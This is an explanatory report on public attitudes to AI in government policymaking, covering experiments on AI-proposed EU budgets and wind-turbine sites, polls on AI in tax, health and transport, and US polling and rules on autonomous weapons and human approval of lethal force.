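In the human-only version, the European Commission drafts the budget, then the member states' governments and the European Parliament debate and amend it. In the joint version, an AI calculates the "optimal" division of the money within a few hours, and the politicians debate and amend its proposal. In the version the researchers treat as AI-only, the AI makes the same calculation, auditors check it, and the Commission's president and budget commissioner sign it.

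| Version | Input legitimacy | Throughput legitimacy | Will the budget achieve its goals? (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | Baseline | Baseline | 3.37 |
| AI proposes, politicians debate | 0.26 lower | No significant difference | 3.29 |
| AI proposes, leaders sign | 0.49 lower | 0.35 lower | 3.15 |

Starke and Lünich measured input legitimacy by asking whether citizens could take part in the decision and influence it, and throughput legitimacy by asking whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. They measured output legitimacy by asking about the budget's goals, such as better transport links, and whether people accepted the decision. Acceptance was 0.35 lower for AI alone than for humans only, and the joint version again made no significant difference.

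AI alone came last on every measure, although the researchers had expected it to beat the politicians on results. But its score for achieving the goals, 3.15, was not significantly different from the joint version's 3.29. The effects were fairly small. The largest was the gap in input legitimacy between humans only and AI alone. The paper reports an effect size of r = 0.25 for that gap, which means the choice of text accounts for only about 6% of the variation in people's answers.

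Humans-only decisions scored highest on input legitimacy, with an average of only 1.90 out of 5, so these results don't show approval of the existing system. The experiment found no significant difference in legitimacy between the joint version and the human one, but fewer than 200 people read each text, and an experiment of that size can miss a small loss. The participants were unpaid volunteers, 59% of them had a higher education, and Starke and Lünich warn that they don't represent Germany as a whole.

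In the experiment's AI-alone version, AI replaces the human drafters and parliament no longer debates the budget. Nobody read a version in which human officials write the budget and two leaders sign it without debate. People might have disliked that just as much, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the penalty was for using AI and how much was for bypassing an elected parliament.

The comparison between the human and joint versions is cleaner, and it is the closest thing here to a test of AI drafting. Elected politicians can debate and amend the budget in both, so the main difference is who makes the first proposal. Having an AI make it lowered input legitimacy somewhat, with no detectable effect on the other legitimacy measures. But participants saw the politicians' role as smaller, rating it 3.41 on a five-point scale in the joint version and 4.45 in the human one, although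 parliament had the same power to amend. They also considered the joint process almost as automated as AI alone (4.16 against 4.52). Many of them apparently thought that whoever writes the first version has already decided a good deal.

### How much say people would give an AI

The distinction between advising and deciding is rather crude, because an adviser can have a lot of influence or almost none. Haesevoets and colleagues (2024), in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?*, therefore looked at how much weight people in the UK would give to an AI and to different groups of humans. Across three studies, people wanted AI to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts. They also preferred an AI that advises these humans to one that decides alone.

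Haesevoets and colleagues conclude that people are sceptical of AI in public decisions and want it to have little weight, but don't want to exclude it completely. People saw AI, much like human experts, as improving results more than giving citizens a voice or making the process fair. They also considered AI more suitable for decisions with little ideological content. By that standard, an AI could reasonably advise on timing the traffic lights on a ring road, but should have less say in whether to charge drivers for using the road.

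People don't want human experts to decide policy alone either. *People's preferred balance between politicians, citizens, and experts in policy-making decisions* (Haesevoets, Verschuere and Roets, 2025), a companion study without AI, found that people want all three groups involved, with a different share for each. So a preference for AI as one contributor among several is partly a preference about how to make policy in general.

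Later research mostly supports the view that people prefer AI as an adviser to AI as a decision-maker, but it adds little direct evidence about policy. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and describe people as more supportive where AI adds to human ability and more sceptical where it replaces human judgement. But their example of adding to human ability is medical diagnosis, while their examples of replacing judgement or threatening rights are security and surveillance, so the difference in support may reflect where AI is used rather than who makes the decision. Only 21 of the 251 studies concern public administration. A more recent German experiment on siting wind turbines compares human decisions with those made jointly by humans and AI, so it provides no evidence about AI deciding alone.

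The Collective Intelligence Project's surveys found a similar preference, but they are weaker evidence about governments' use of AI because in them the citizen, rather than an official, keeps the final decision. Someone who wants AI to help her understand a tax bill before she votes does not necessarily approve of the finance minister using it to write one.

The studies are fairly strong evidence that people prefer AI that advises officials to AI that decides for them. This preference appears before and after ChatGPT's release, in Germany, the UK and Japan, and in a randomised experiment as well as ordinary surveys. People's willingness to accept an AI adviser at all varies much more, depending on the country, the task and the wording of the question.

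### When a minister signs an AI's draft unchanged

None of this research directly covers AI drafting. To see where drafting falls between assisting and deciding, suppose again that a finance minister wants to raise fuel tax by five pence, this time without hurting farmers. Her department gives an AI these two instructions, and it writes the regulation. The draft exempts diesel for farms of more than five hectares, allows haulage companies to pay quarterly, and takes effect on 1 April. The minister signs it unchanged.

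When a minister signs an AI-written draft without changing it, the AI has formally assisted her, because she could have rejected the draft and it became law only when she signed it. Ministers have always signed documents that other people wrote, and the civil servants who wrote them aren't considered to have made the decision. The lack of changes doesn't prove that she delegated the decision, since she may have read every clause, asked for two alternatives, and concluded that the draft was good. If every unchanged draft counted as delegation, a trivial edit would be enough to make the decision hers.

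One argument for calling this delegation is that the minister chose only five pence and some protection for farmers, and the AI set the limit at five hectares. A family with four hectares of vegetables will pay the full tax because of that limit, which the minister may never have noticed. König argues that democratic politics has to contain conflicts between people who want different things as well as find the best output. Where to set the limit is one of those conflicts, between small farms and large ones, even if it looks like a technical detail.

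A useful test is whether the minister would have objected to a different draft. Suppose the AI had written ten hectares. If she would have noticed and objected, her judgement determined the rule, even though she changed nothing. If she would have signed it just as readily, the AI determined the rule. The signature and the text are the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes other evidence, such as how long she had the draft, whether she saw any alternatives, and whether anyone told her which farms would lose out.

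The test can also give different results for different parts of the same document. This minister would surely have noticed a tax of fifty pence, so she decided the rate. She may have delegated the farm limit and the payment dates without knowing it. Asking which choices a human made is therefore more accurate than classifying the whole regulation as assistance or delegation.

Some delegation of detail is normal in government. A civil servant would also have chosen the five hectares, and the minister would have been just as unaware of it. But a civil servant can explain why she picked that number and warn the minister in advance that smallholders will be angry. An AI can produce an explanation if asked, but the explanation may be plausible without being the actual reason for the number.

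Checking the draft is harder still if the minister's other information also comes from AI. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* points out that a chatbot summarising a policy area for an official filters what the official sees, much as software that sorts consultation replies does. If the same system writes the regulation and the briefing note recommending it, and the note doesn't mention smallholders, the minister can carefully read everything she is given and still miss the problem.

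The law may also consider whether an official used judgement before signing. In *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, Zerilli and colleagues examine automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without enough checking, in the British public sector. They warn that officials who do this may be unlawfully "fettering" their discretion, which means restricting their own judgement when the law expects them to use it, or improperly delegating it. They don't claim that a court has struck down a regulation for this reason. But the power to reject a recommendation may not be enough if an official never seriously considers using it.

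Starke and Lünich's experiment gives some idea of how the public might see the minister's signature. In their "AI alone" version, auditors checked the AI's budget and two leaders signed it. The researchers still classed the AI as the sole decision-maker, and participants rated that version less fair than the one with a debate. However, participants gave the signatures some weight. They rated the role of politicians at 2.63 out of 5, well below the 3.41 for the version with a debate but well above the minimum.

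This makes it risky to apply either of the British averages to AI drafting. The people who reject AI in both roles will presumably dislike an AI-written fuel tax however carefully the minister reads it. The three in ten or more who reject AI only as a decision-maker might accept or reject the tax, depending on whether they believe the minister made the choices in it. Calling the drafting tool an assistant will not necessarily persuade them that the minister did.

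*When GenAI writes public foresight reports* (2025) comes closer to testing AI policy drafting than the other studies do. In the experiment, 307 people judged government reports about future trends, and the researchers examined the effects of the reports' actual and perceived authorship. They measured how convincing the reports were and how willing people were to read them, but someone can find a report convincing and still object to a machine having written it. A foresight report also imposes no obligations on the public, as a tax does. A direct test would tell everyone that an AI had drafted the fuel tax, then randomly vary whether the minister signed it unread, signed it after a week of scrutiny, or rewrote the farm exemption herself.

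## Tax, economic, health and transport policy

Pollsters often name a field, such as health or transport, and ask whether people want AI in it. But each field includes services, decisions on individual cases, and general rules. In health, a hospital can use AI to schedule appointments, a doctor to diagnose a patient, and a ministry to draft the rule on which drugs the health service pays for. Most of the figures concern services and individual cases, and none of the surveys below asked people, field by field, whether AI may draft the rules.

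### Support by field in the UK

In November 2025 the polling company Opinium asked 2,050 UK adults about AI in different public services. Nesta's *Five essential insights for public sector managers on AI and public trust*, from the innovation foundation that commissioned the poll, gives these results:

| Service | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 37% | 25% | 38% |
| Health | 38% | 31% | 31% |
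| Education | 36% | 30% | 34% |
| Social care | 29% | 34% | 37% |
| Policing and criminal justice | 28% | 38% | 34% |

The top three services are almost level on support, but transport has fewer opponents. No service has majority support, and around a third of people took neither side on each. Asked to choose between two views, 41% leaned towards the view that AI is dangerous or unproven and has no place in the public sector, and 29% towards wide adoption. Only 18% thought saving money should matter more than public support when a public body chooses an AI tool, while 46% thought the reverse. Nesta gives the share of people who trust the public sector to use AI responsibly as 23% in its article and 40% in its press release. Neither explains the difference, so this result is best not relied on.

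The low support for AI in social care may have a lot to do with how vague the question was. "AI in social care" could mean a program that decides who gets a carer, or one that takes notes. When Nesta held workshops with 137 people about Magic Notes, which transcribes and summarises social workers' meetings, 83% were positive about it by the end and 74% thought its benefits outweighed its risks. Some of that enthusiasm must come from the three and a half hours of information and discussion, and some from the state of social care, since only 13% were satisfied with the current process. Still, the gap between 29% and 83% within social care is far wider than any gap between fields in the poll.

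Nesta held similar workshops on Consult, the UK government's tool for sorting consultation replies. This allows a rare comparison between a tool that helps run a service (Magic Notes) and one that helps make policy (Consult). In Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?*, 60% of 144 people were positive about Consult and 45% thought its benefits outweighed its risks. Both figures are well below those for Magic Notes, and chance is unlikely to explain the gaps, even with such small groups.

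Participants liked Consult because it does a narrow job and makes no decisions. When they could choose up to three safeguards, 85% included human oversight. Participants also wanted people to check more of the replies on sensitive or local topics. Some worried that an American company's model might have a political bias, or that the tool would change who replies to consultations. The two tools differ in many ways, so policymaking may not be the reason for the lower score. Nesta ran this workshop with the team that built Consult, and it also offers these workshops to public bodies to gauge and build confidence.

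### Nine uses in 44 countries

Carrasco, Littig and colleagues (2026), in *Citizens Are Open to Public AI Services. Governments Must Seize the Opportunity*, report a survey by the consultancy BCG. It asked about nine government uses of AI without tying most of them to a field. Five of them bear on the difference between services, cases and rules:

| Use | Comfortable | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
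| Giving information and services at any hour through chatbots or assistants | 66% | 28% |
| Detecting fraud, for example in tax or benefits, and following up automatically | 63% | 31% |
| Working out which services a person qualifies for and acting for them | 60% | 33% |
| Handling administrative tasks from start to finish, such as drafting documents, summarising meetings and reviewing consultation replies | 57% | 37% |
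| Making automated decisions to grant approval or access to public services | 52% | 41% |

The fourth row is the closest to AI drafting, but its 57% doesn't measure support for AI-written laws. The row combines three tasks in one answer, the "documents" could be letters or minutes, and "from start to finish" doesn't specify whether an official checks the result.

The 52% who are comfortable with automated decisions probably have simple ones in mind. In the same survey, 65% wanted a human involved, either every time AI assists or as the final authority in complex cases. Only 22% would leave all digital services to AI.

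All these figures are likely too high for the general public. BCG surveyed people who describe themselves as regular internet users, and 64% of them use AI tools at least once a week. For comparison, the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025) found that 23% of UK workers used generative AI weekly at work. This matters because self-described AI experts in BCG's sample were almost seven times as likely as people with no experience of AI to see more benefits than risks in government AI. BCG nevertheless calls the results statistically representative of the general population. It also advises governments, and it concludes from the survey that they should hurry.

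For its 2019 report, BCG asked more than 14,000 internet users about 13 decisions that a computer might make instead of a person, and found a similar order of preferences. Support was strong for managing traffic and high for administering tax and welfare, and 51% agreed with letting a computer make medical diagnoses. Decisions in the justice system were the exception, and 51% disagreed with letting a computer determine guilt in a criminal trial. The two rounds covered different uses, so they can't show whether acceptance has grown.

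### Tax and benefits

In the OECD's 2024 Risks That Matter survey, 40% of people across 27 countries thought it good for users if AI helps to process and approve applications for social programmes, 25% thought it was not, and 30% were unsure. The OECD calls this support "tepid". "Process and approve" could mean anything from noticing a missing payslip to awarding a pension, and respondents had to guess which was meant.

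Many people doubt the government more than they doubt the software. In the OECD's report on the survey, Frey and Thomas note that only 32% trust their government with the data it collects through AI and other digital tools, while 37% do not. The OECD also found that 44% are confident that governments would use AI to assess benefit claims only when it is safe and trustworthy.

BCG's respondents were more comfortable with AI that looks for fraud (63%) than with AI that grants access to services (52%), perhaps because they imagined themselves as applicants and other people as fraudsters. This preference is odd, given how badly fraud detection can go. Carrasco and colleagues themselves describe a self-learning algorithm in one European country that flagged parents who had made small mistakes on child benefit forms. The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of families, the government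 fell, and the total cost was an estimated $13 billion or more.

Unlike the casework above, a tax rule combines a technical question, which evidence can settle at least roughly, with a choice between values that evidence can't settle. Suppose a country taxes spending at 20%, and people spend £100 billion a year on the taxed goods, so the tax raises £20 billion. The finance ministry is considering a rate of 22%, which would raise £22 billion if nobody changed their habits. An AI predicts that higher prices will reduce spending to £97 billion, so the new rate would raise £21.34 billion.

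The revenue prediction is technical because the ministry can compare it with actual receipts a year later. If the AI is usually closer than the ministry's economists, that is a good reason to use it. But the extra £1.34 billion could also come from a higher tax on top incomes. AI can estimate how much either option would cost a pensioner or a surgeon, but tax receipts can't show which of them should pay. A draft bill has to specify who pays, so unless ministers have already decided, an AI's draft will include a choice they haven't made.

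### Budgets and interest rates

For economic policy, the best evidence on public opinion is still Starke and Lünich's experiment on the EU budget. Respondents saw somewhat less input legitimacy in an AI proposal that politicians could amend, but the experiment detected no other loss. The Tony Blair Institute reports that 39% of UK adults see AI as more of a risk to the economy and 20% as more of an opportunity, but respondents were judging AI's effect on jobs and growth, not its use in policymaking. They could hold either view and still want the Treasury to use AI for forecasts.

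There appears to be no published poll on whether the public would accept AI setting interest rates. Central bankers themselves are cautious. A Slashdot news item describes a survey by the Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum, whose working group of ten central banks manages about $6.5 trillion in assets. AI is not a core part of operations at most of these banks, and one participant insisted that decisions must remain with people, though central bankers have a personal interest in that view.

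VoxEU's *When artificial intelligence becomes a central banker*, a column that Naked Capitalism reposted in 2023, divides work between AI and humans by how closely it follows a known pattern. Routine economic analysis has standard methods and a long record for an AI to learn from. The column suggests humans have an advantage in a financial crisis, because a central banker may face one only once in her career and might then have to set her own objectives.

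Objectives matter in ordinary months too. Suppose a central bank is aiming for 2% inflation and 5% unemployment. Unemployment is on target, but inflation is at 4%. An AI forecasts that both will stay where they are if the bank leaves its interest rate alone. If the bank raises the rate, inflation will fall to 3% and unemployment will rise to 6%. Economists often compare such outcomes with a loss function, which adds up the squared misses:

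loss = (inflation − 2)² + w × (unemployment − 5)²

Leaving the rate alone gives a loss of 4. Raising it gives a loss of 1 + w, so raising it is better whenever w is below 3. Given the same forecast, a bank that cares equally about both misses (w = 1) will raise the rate, while one that cares four times as much about unemployment (w = 4) will not. An AI could study old decisions to estimate the w that past committees used, but that would only show what those committees cared about. People must choose w, though the law that sets a central bank's mandate usually settles part of that choice.

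In *AI-Driven Decision Support for Public Budgeting*, Dhungel, Watermann and colleagues studied how German states and municipalities prepare their budgets. Officials have to manage large amounts of financial data and also reconcile political, economic and social interests. One of the problems the researchers identified was information overload, which AI could relieve. Officials who understand the figures would still have to decide what to fund, such as a swimming pool or a library.

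### Health

People are fairly willing to let AI diagnose them. In a 2022 study by the Tony Blair Institute, 54% of UK respondents accepted AI diagnosis of minor health problems and 49% accepted it for fatal diseases. Among people over 55, the figures were 62% and 57%. Older people are generally warier of AI, but they are also more likely to need a diagnosis soon. As with social care, people seem more accepting when the question names a specific task. Nesta found only 38% support for AI in the health service as a whole, though the two polls were three years apart and asked different questions.

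None of these surveys covers general rules in health, such as which drugs a public health service will pay for. To make those rules, health economists often count quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as 1, and a year with pain or disability counts as less.

Suppose a new drug costs £24,000 more per patient than the existing treatment and gives each patient one extra year of life in pain. If a year with that much pain counts as 0.8 of a healthy year, the drug costs £24,000 ÷ 0.8 = £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY). A health service will buy it if its spending limit is £35,000 per QALY, but not if the limit is £25,000. AI may well be better than people at estimating the extra year from trials and patient records. But it can't work out the spending limit from those data, because the limit depends on what else the country wants to do with the money.

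Counting a painful year as 0.8 of a healthy one is a second value choice in this sum, and it is easier to miss than the first. If the figure were 0.6, the drug would cost £40,000 per QALY and neither health service would buy it. Researchers can ask people how they rate such a year, but someone must decide whether to ask those who live with the pain or those who imagine it. An AI that drafts an assessment of the drug might take the 0.8 from an old study and present it among the clinical results. A minister who sets the spending limit carefully could still miss that number, as with the five-hectare limit in the fuel tax.

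### Transport

Traffic management is among the most popular uses of AI in government. The Tony Blair Institute cites Ipsos surveys from 2023 and 2024 in which UK adults who were comfortable with AI analysing live traffic data to improve traffic flow outnumbered those who were uncomfortable by 53 percentage points. For AI that targets adverts at people based on their political preferences, those who were uncomfortable outnumbered those who were comfortable by 57 points.

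Transport is also the field where the US government has gone furthest in planning for AI-written rules, but drivers' approval of well-timed traffic lights doesn't show that they support such rules. Writing rules involves value choices, such as whether to lower a city road's speed limit from 30 to 20 miles an hour. An AI might predict that the lower limit would prevent two serious injuries a year and delay each of the road's 10,000 daily drivers by 30 seconds. The delays would total about 30,000 hours a year, or 15,000 hours for each injury avoided. Parents at a school on the road may disagree with taxi drivers about whether the safety gain justifies the delay.

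Even timing traffic lights involves a small choice of this kind. The program has to minimise something, and if it minimises the average delay for cars, someone on crutches may wait a long time to cross. Few people argue about it, probably because almost everybody wants shorter queues.

### Siting wind turbines in Germany

The best evidence on AI that helps to make policy comes from energy. *With AI through the energy crisis* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment, meaning that the researchers published their hypotheses before collecting the data. They ran it in Germany in July and August 2022, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The 1,205 participants matched the population on age, gender and education. Each read a neutral explanation of AI and then one of four texts of about 250 words on how the authorities choose land for wind turbines.

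In half the texts, an AI proposes the sites using technical and geographical data and figures on local acceptance and who lives nearby, and the regional authority must approve its proposals. In the other half, a citizens' council selects the sites and a regional authority approves them. One version of each text also quotes the economics minister, Robert Habeck, calling energy a weapon in an economic conflict and renewables the way to become secure. The researchers wanted to know whether people accept AI more readily when the government presents the issue as a threat to national security.

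Participants rated the decision on scales from 1 to 5:

| | Council, no security quote | AI, no security quote | Council, security quote | AI, security quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens could influence it (input) | 2.98 | 2.76 | 3.04 | 2.79 |
| The process was fair (throughput) | 3.08 | 3.09 | 3.20 | 3.16 |
| It will achieve its goals (output) | 3.40 | 3.42 | 3.51 | 3.50 |
| I approve of the decision (output) | 3.33 | 3.30 | 3.42 | 3.34 |

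AI lowered input legitimacy by 0.23 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of differences that fit the data reasonably well) from 0.12 to 0.34. This is close to the 0.26-point drop for the joint version in the EU budget experiment. The effect is small and accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in people's answers.

Lünich and colleagues found no significant difference on the other three measures. This result is more informative than the similar one for the EU budget because about 600 people read each type of text, compared with fewer than 200. For fairness, the interval runs from 0.09 points in favour of AI to 0.11 points in favour of the council, so if AI makes the process seem less fair, the effect is very small.

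The researchers make clear that the comparison isn't purely between humans and AI. Citizens' councils are not a routine part of German planning, so participants compared AI with an unusually democratic alternative. Some of the loss in input legitimacy may come from the missing council, and the AI might have lost less against an ordinary planning office. For the same reason, the AI version's tie on fairness is impressive.

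Habeck's quotation made no significant difference to any rating, with or without AI. But this part of the experiment was much less precise, and the data are compatible with the security message nearly cancelling the loss in input legitimacy or doubling it. The message may also have added little, because Germans already knew in the summer of 2022 that gas supplies were a security matter. People who hadn't seen the quotation rated the role of a national security threat in the decision at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 3.4 among those who had. So the experiment gives governments no reason to expect that talk of an emergency will win support for AI, but it doesn't prove that such talk never works.

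Choosing sites for wind turbines also has a technical part and a value choice. AI can predict how much electricity a hill will yield and how loud the turbines will be in the nearest bedroom, but it can't determine how many disturbed households the electricity justifies. Adding data on local acceptance doesn't solve this and may hide the problem, because a program that selects places with little recorded opposition will tend to put turbines near people who rarely complain, or whose complaints never make it into the data.

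### What is known about each use

| Field | Running a service | Deciding a case | Drafting or proposing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | — | 63% comfortable with automated fraud checks (tax and benefits together) | — |
| Benefits | — | 40% think it good for users, 25% do not | — |
| Budgets | Does not apply | Does not apply | Less input legitimacy for an AI proposal, no other detectable loss |
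| Interest rates | Does not apply | Does not apply | — |
| Health | 38% support AI in the health service, 31% oppose it | 54% accept diagnosis of minor problems | — |
| Transport | Comfort with traffic management 53 points ahead of discomfort | — | — |
| Energy | — | — | Less input legitimacy for AI-proposed wind sites, no other detectable loss |

A dash means none of the surveys above gives a figure. The numbers come from different countries, years and questions, so a higher number in one row doesn't show that people prefer AI in that field.

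The last column contains only two experiments, both German. In both, the AI proposed how to divide something, money in one case and land in the other, but didn't write the text of a law. The Nesta workshops, in which the policy tool scored well below the note-taker, are a reason not to fill the gaps in that column with the figures to their left. People who accept AI diagnosis, for instance, might not accept an AI-drafted rule on which drugs to fund.

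### Why acceptance might differ between fields

One possible reason is that some goals are easier to measure than others. People agree that shorter traffic jams are better, and they can time their own delays. A budget has no single measure of success, so people can't easily tell whether an AI has improved it.

How easily people can see errors could matter for similar reasons. If an AI mistimes traffic lights, a queue forms the same morning and an engineer can correct the timing by the afternoon. A wrongly refused benefit is obvious to the claimant but may look like a success in the department's statistics. Nobody can observe what a different interest rate would have done. Health doesn't fit this explanation very well, because a missed cancer can stay hidden for years, yet people accept AI diagnosis quite readily.

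A third explanation is that people disagree about values more in some fields, such as wind power, than in others. Lünich and colleagues cite surveys in which 81% of Germans wanted faster expansion of wind power and 50% generally accepted wind farms on land, but only 35% accepted one within 500 metres of their home. In the experiment, participants' attitudes to wind power strongly predicted whether they approved of the decision, but it made no detectable difference whether an AI or a council had proposed the sites. Disputes over an AI-drafted tax may likewise be mostly about the tax rather than the use of AI.

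Acceptance probably also depends on whose interests the AI serves. A diagnosis helps the patient, while an eligibility check may cost the claimant her income. The Tony Blair Institute found the same divide in the workplace, where 40% of UK adults were comfortable with AI that personalises employees' training and 17% with AI that monitors their performance. Whose interests the AI serves would explain the scepticism about its use in welfare decisions and policing at least as well as any difference in how measurable the goals are. None of the surveys asked people for their reasons in each field, so the results can't separate these explanations.

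If disputed values are an important part of the answer, acceptance of AI drafting may vary less between fields than acceptance of AI in services does. Timing traffic lights is much less contentious than assessing benefit claims, but setting a speed limit and writing a benefit rule both involve choosing who loses out. A pollster could test this cheaply by asking the same people whether they accept AI timing traffic lights and AI drafting speed limits.

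## Military decisions

Defence is the field where pollsters have most often asked who should make a particular decision. They nearly always ask about the decision to kill somebody, though a defence ministry can also use AI for many other tasks, including writing its policy.

### Four uses of AI in defence

Suppose an army suspects that a warehouse on the edge of a village holds rockets. An AI can analyse the intelligence, for instance by counting lorries in satellite photographs. It can help plan the operation by proposing which aircraft to send and when. It could also decide to use force and launch a missile without an officer's approval. Officials could later have an AI draft defence policy or part of a budget, such as a paper on how many more missiles to buy.

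Analysis, planning and the use of force are hard to keep apart in practice. If software marks a warehouse as a rocket store and an officer has thirty seconds to object, the software's analysis largely determines the decision. For a similar reason, *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Policy drafting is easier to separate from action, because writing a document does not directly kill anyone.

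### Polls on lethal force

In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), 79% of US adults say a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Three-quarters say AI is not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. The polling company conducted the survey for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank in Washington.

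The company interviewed 1,976 people online on a single day, 25 February 2026, and weighted the sample to match the adult population. At the time, the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) was threatening the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department soon barred Claude and declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) presents the poll as evidence on that dispute. A one-day poll during a public dispute is not ideal for measuring settled opinion. However, 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute and only 12% had heard a lot, so the news probably doesn't explain most of the 79%.

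Morning Consult asked similar questions on 6–8 March for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards. ARI's *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes a national sample of 2,200 adults.

| Question, shortened | Sponsor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Should a human always make the final decision before lethal force? | ITIF | 79% yes |
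| Is AI still too unreliable for life-or-death military decisions without oversight? | ITIF | 75% yes |
| What should the US do about AI-controlled weapons? | ITIF | 21% develop and deploy, 49% research but not deploy, 13% no research |
| Should a human operator have to approve lethal force by an AI-powered system? | ARI | 72% support, 13% oppose |
| Should AI weapons ever be allowed to decide alone to take a life in war? | ARI | 29% agree, 57% disagree |

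A large majority in both polls wants human approval, but the last two rows suggest that some supporters would allow exceptions. At least 15% of ARI's respondents favoured mandatory approval but did not rule out letting an AI weapon decide alone. They may have been thinking of cases such as a ship under missile attack, or they may not have thought much about the question.

The ITIF questions also mix a permanent objection ("always") with one that better software could resolve ("not yet reliable"). At least 54% of respondents must have agreed with both statements, and the poll doesn't show how many of them would drop the "always" if the software improved.

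In each party, 81% agreed that humans should make the final decision. The overall figure is lower because other respondents agreed less often. The parties differ more on the weapons themselves, with 35% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats in favor of developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons. A Republican can consistently support both such weapons and human approval of each shot, and the two results together suggest that a fair number do.

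### Intelligence analysis and whole armies

CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,500 US adults on 16–19 March 2026 about using AI to analyse military and intelligence data. CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) reports "some collective skepticism" about whether the military should use AI for this. People who wouldn't let AI handle their finances or drive their taxi were also more likely to oppose it. The result suggests that public concern about military AI isn't limited to firing weapons. It may also reflect a general wariness of AI more than any view about intelligence work, since few respondents probably knew what analysts do.

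However, 35% of young US voters in the Heartland Institute's poll would let an AI control the world's largest militaries. The Christian Post's *Young adults would give AI broad gov't powers over speech, religion* puts the figure at 40% for those aged 18 to 24. This proposal is very different from letting an American drone choose whom to shoot, because its stated purpose was to reduce deaths from war and it covered every large military at once. A respondent could picture a single AI keeping the peace, with no hostile army left to fight.

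The broadest survey evidence from outside the United States comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Respondents chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

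People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, and this preference was about as strong for warfare as for the other uses. For warfare, they also preferred that governments rather than firms write the rules, and their preference for international rules was clearer than for the workplace or policing. The experiment did not test whether people think a person must approve an attack, so it doesn't show whether the 79% found in the United States holds elsewhere.

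ITIF also found that 53% of respondents said AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as autonomous weapons, while 29% said companies should have to give the military full access. This is compatible with Americans' preference for government rules, because someone may want the government to write the rules and still want a company to be able to refuse as long as those rules seem too weak.

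None of these polls asked specifically about planning operations or about drafting defence policy.

### The case for a human decision, and the replies

Under the laws of war, whoever attacks must distinguish combatants from civilians, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Recognising a tank is partly a technical task, but deciding how many civilian deaths are acceptable to destroy a rocket store is a value choice. An officer who makes that choice recklessly can stand trial, while software cannot. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or where and when. Without knowing this, that person can hardly weigh the harm the attack would cause.

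In a statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon places responsibility for lawful use on the operator and the chain of command, not on the software. That establishes who is to blame after an unlawful strike, but it doesn't supply the judgement that was missing beforehand. This position is more convincing for weapons with narrow limits, because a commander who sets a system to shoot down missiles over open sea for one hour can foresee quite well what it will hit.

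Another argument is that killing a person violates human dignity if nobody considered whether he should live, even if the attack is lawful. But artillery crews who fire at map coordinates don't consider this about each person they might kill, so the argument also condemns a lot of ordinary warfare, unless it is worse for a machine to select someone because he fits a profile. Civilians may also care more about whether they are hit than about who considered their case.

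The risk of escalation gives states a more self-interested reason to keep people in charge. Suppose two warships with automated defences are in a narrow strait, and a faulty sensor on one reports an incoming missile. That ship could fire, and the other could fire back, before either captain had heard the alarm. If the systems had to wait for approval, the captains might have time to call each other. Captains can panic too, but they act more slowly than automated systems. US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary in June about the risks to American troops, allies and partners from any rapid change to the rules on autonomous weapons, including changes that would shorten testing or limit human judgement.

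Speed is also the main argument for removing the human. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes unpublished US military targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026. The doctrine envisages a move from humans who initiate actions to AI that initiates them "with human monitoring", and it suggests that fast wars and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems. But it also says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. The argument from speed is strong when a missile will hit a ship in 20 seconds and approval takes 30, but much weaker for an attack on the warehouse outside the village, which will still be there tomorrow.

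Autonomous weapons might also make fewer mistakes, because software doesn't get tired or frightened and has no life of its own to protect. If soldiers at a checkpoint mistook 5 in every 100 civilian vehicles for military ones and software mistook only 2, that would be a strong argument for the software. But soldiers' errors vary from person to person, while every copy of a program may make the same one. If all the software's errors involved one model of tractor, it could attack every such tractor along the front before anyone corrected it. The software would then make fewer errors on average but do far more harm on its worst day. Such claims are hard to check against real wars, because public information often doesn't show how far humans were involved in a given attack.

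### The rules in force

The central American rule, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a government paper that says "appropriate" is a flexible term and does not set one level of human judgment.

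The directive therefore doesn't require a person to approve each strike, although most respondents in the American polls want that. Pentagon statements go further than the directive. One official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. The department could change this current practice without breaking the directive, and the new targeting doctrine already anticipates such a change.

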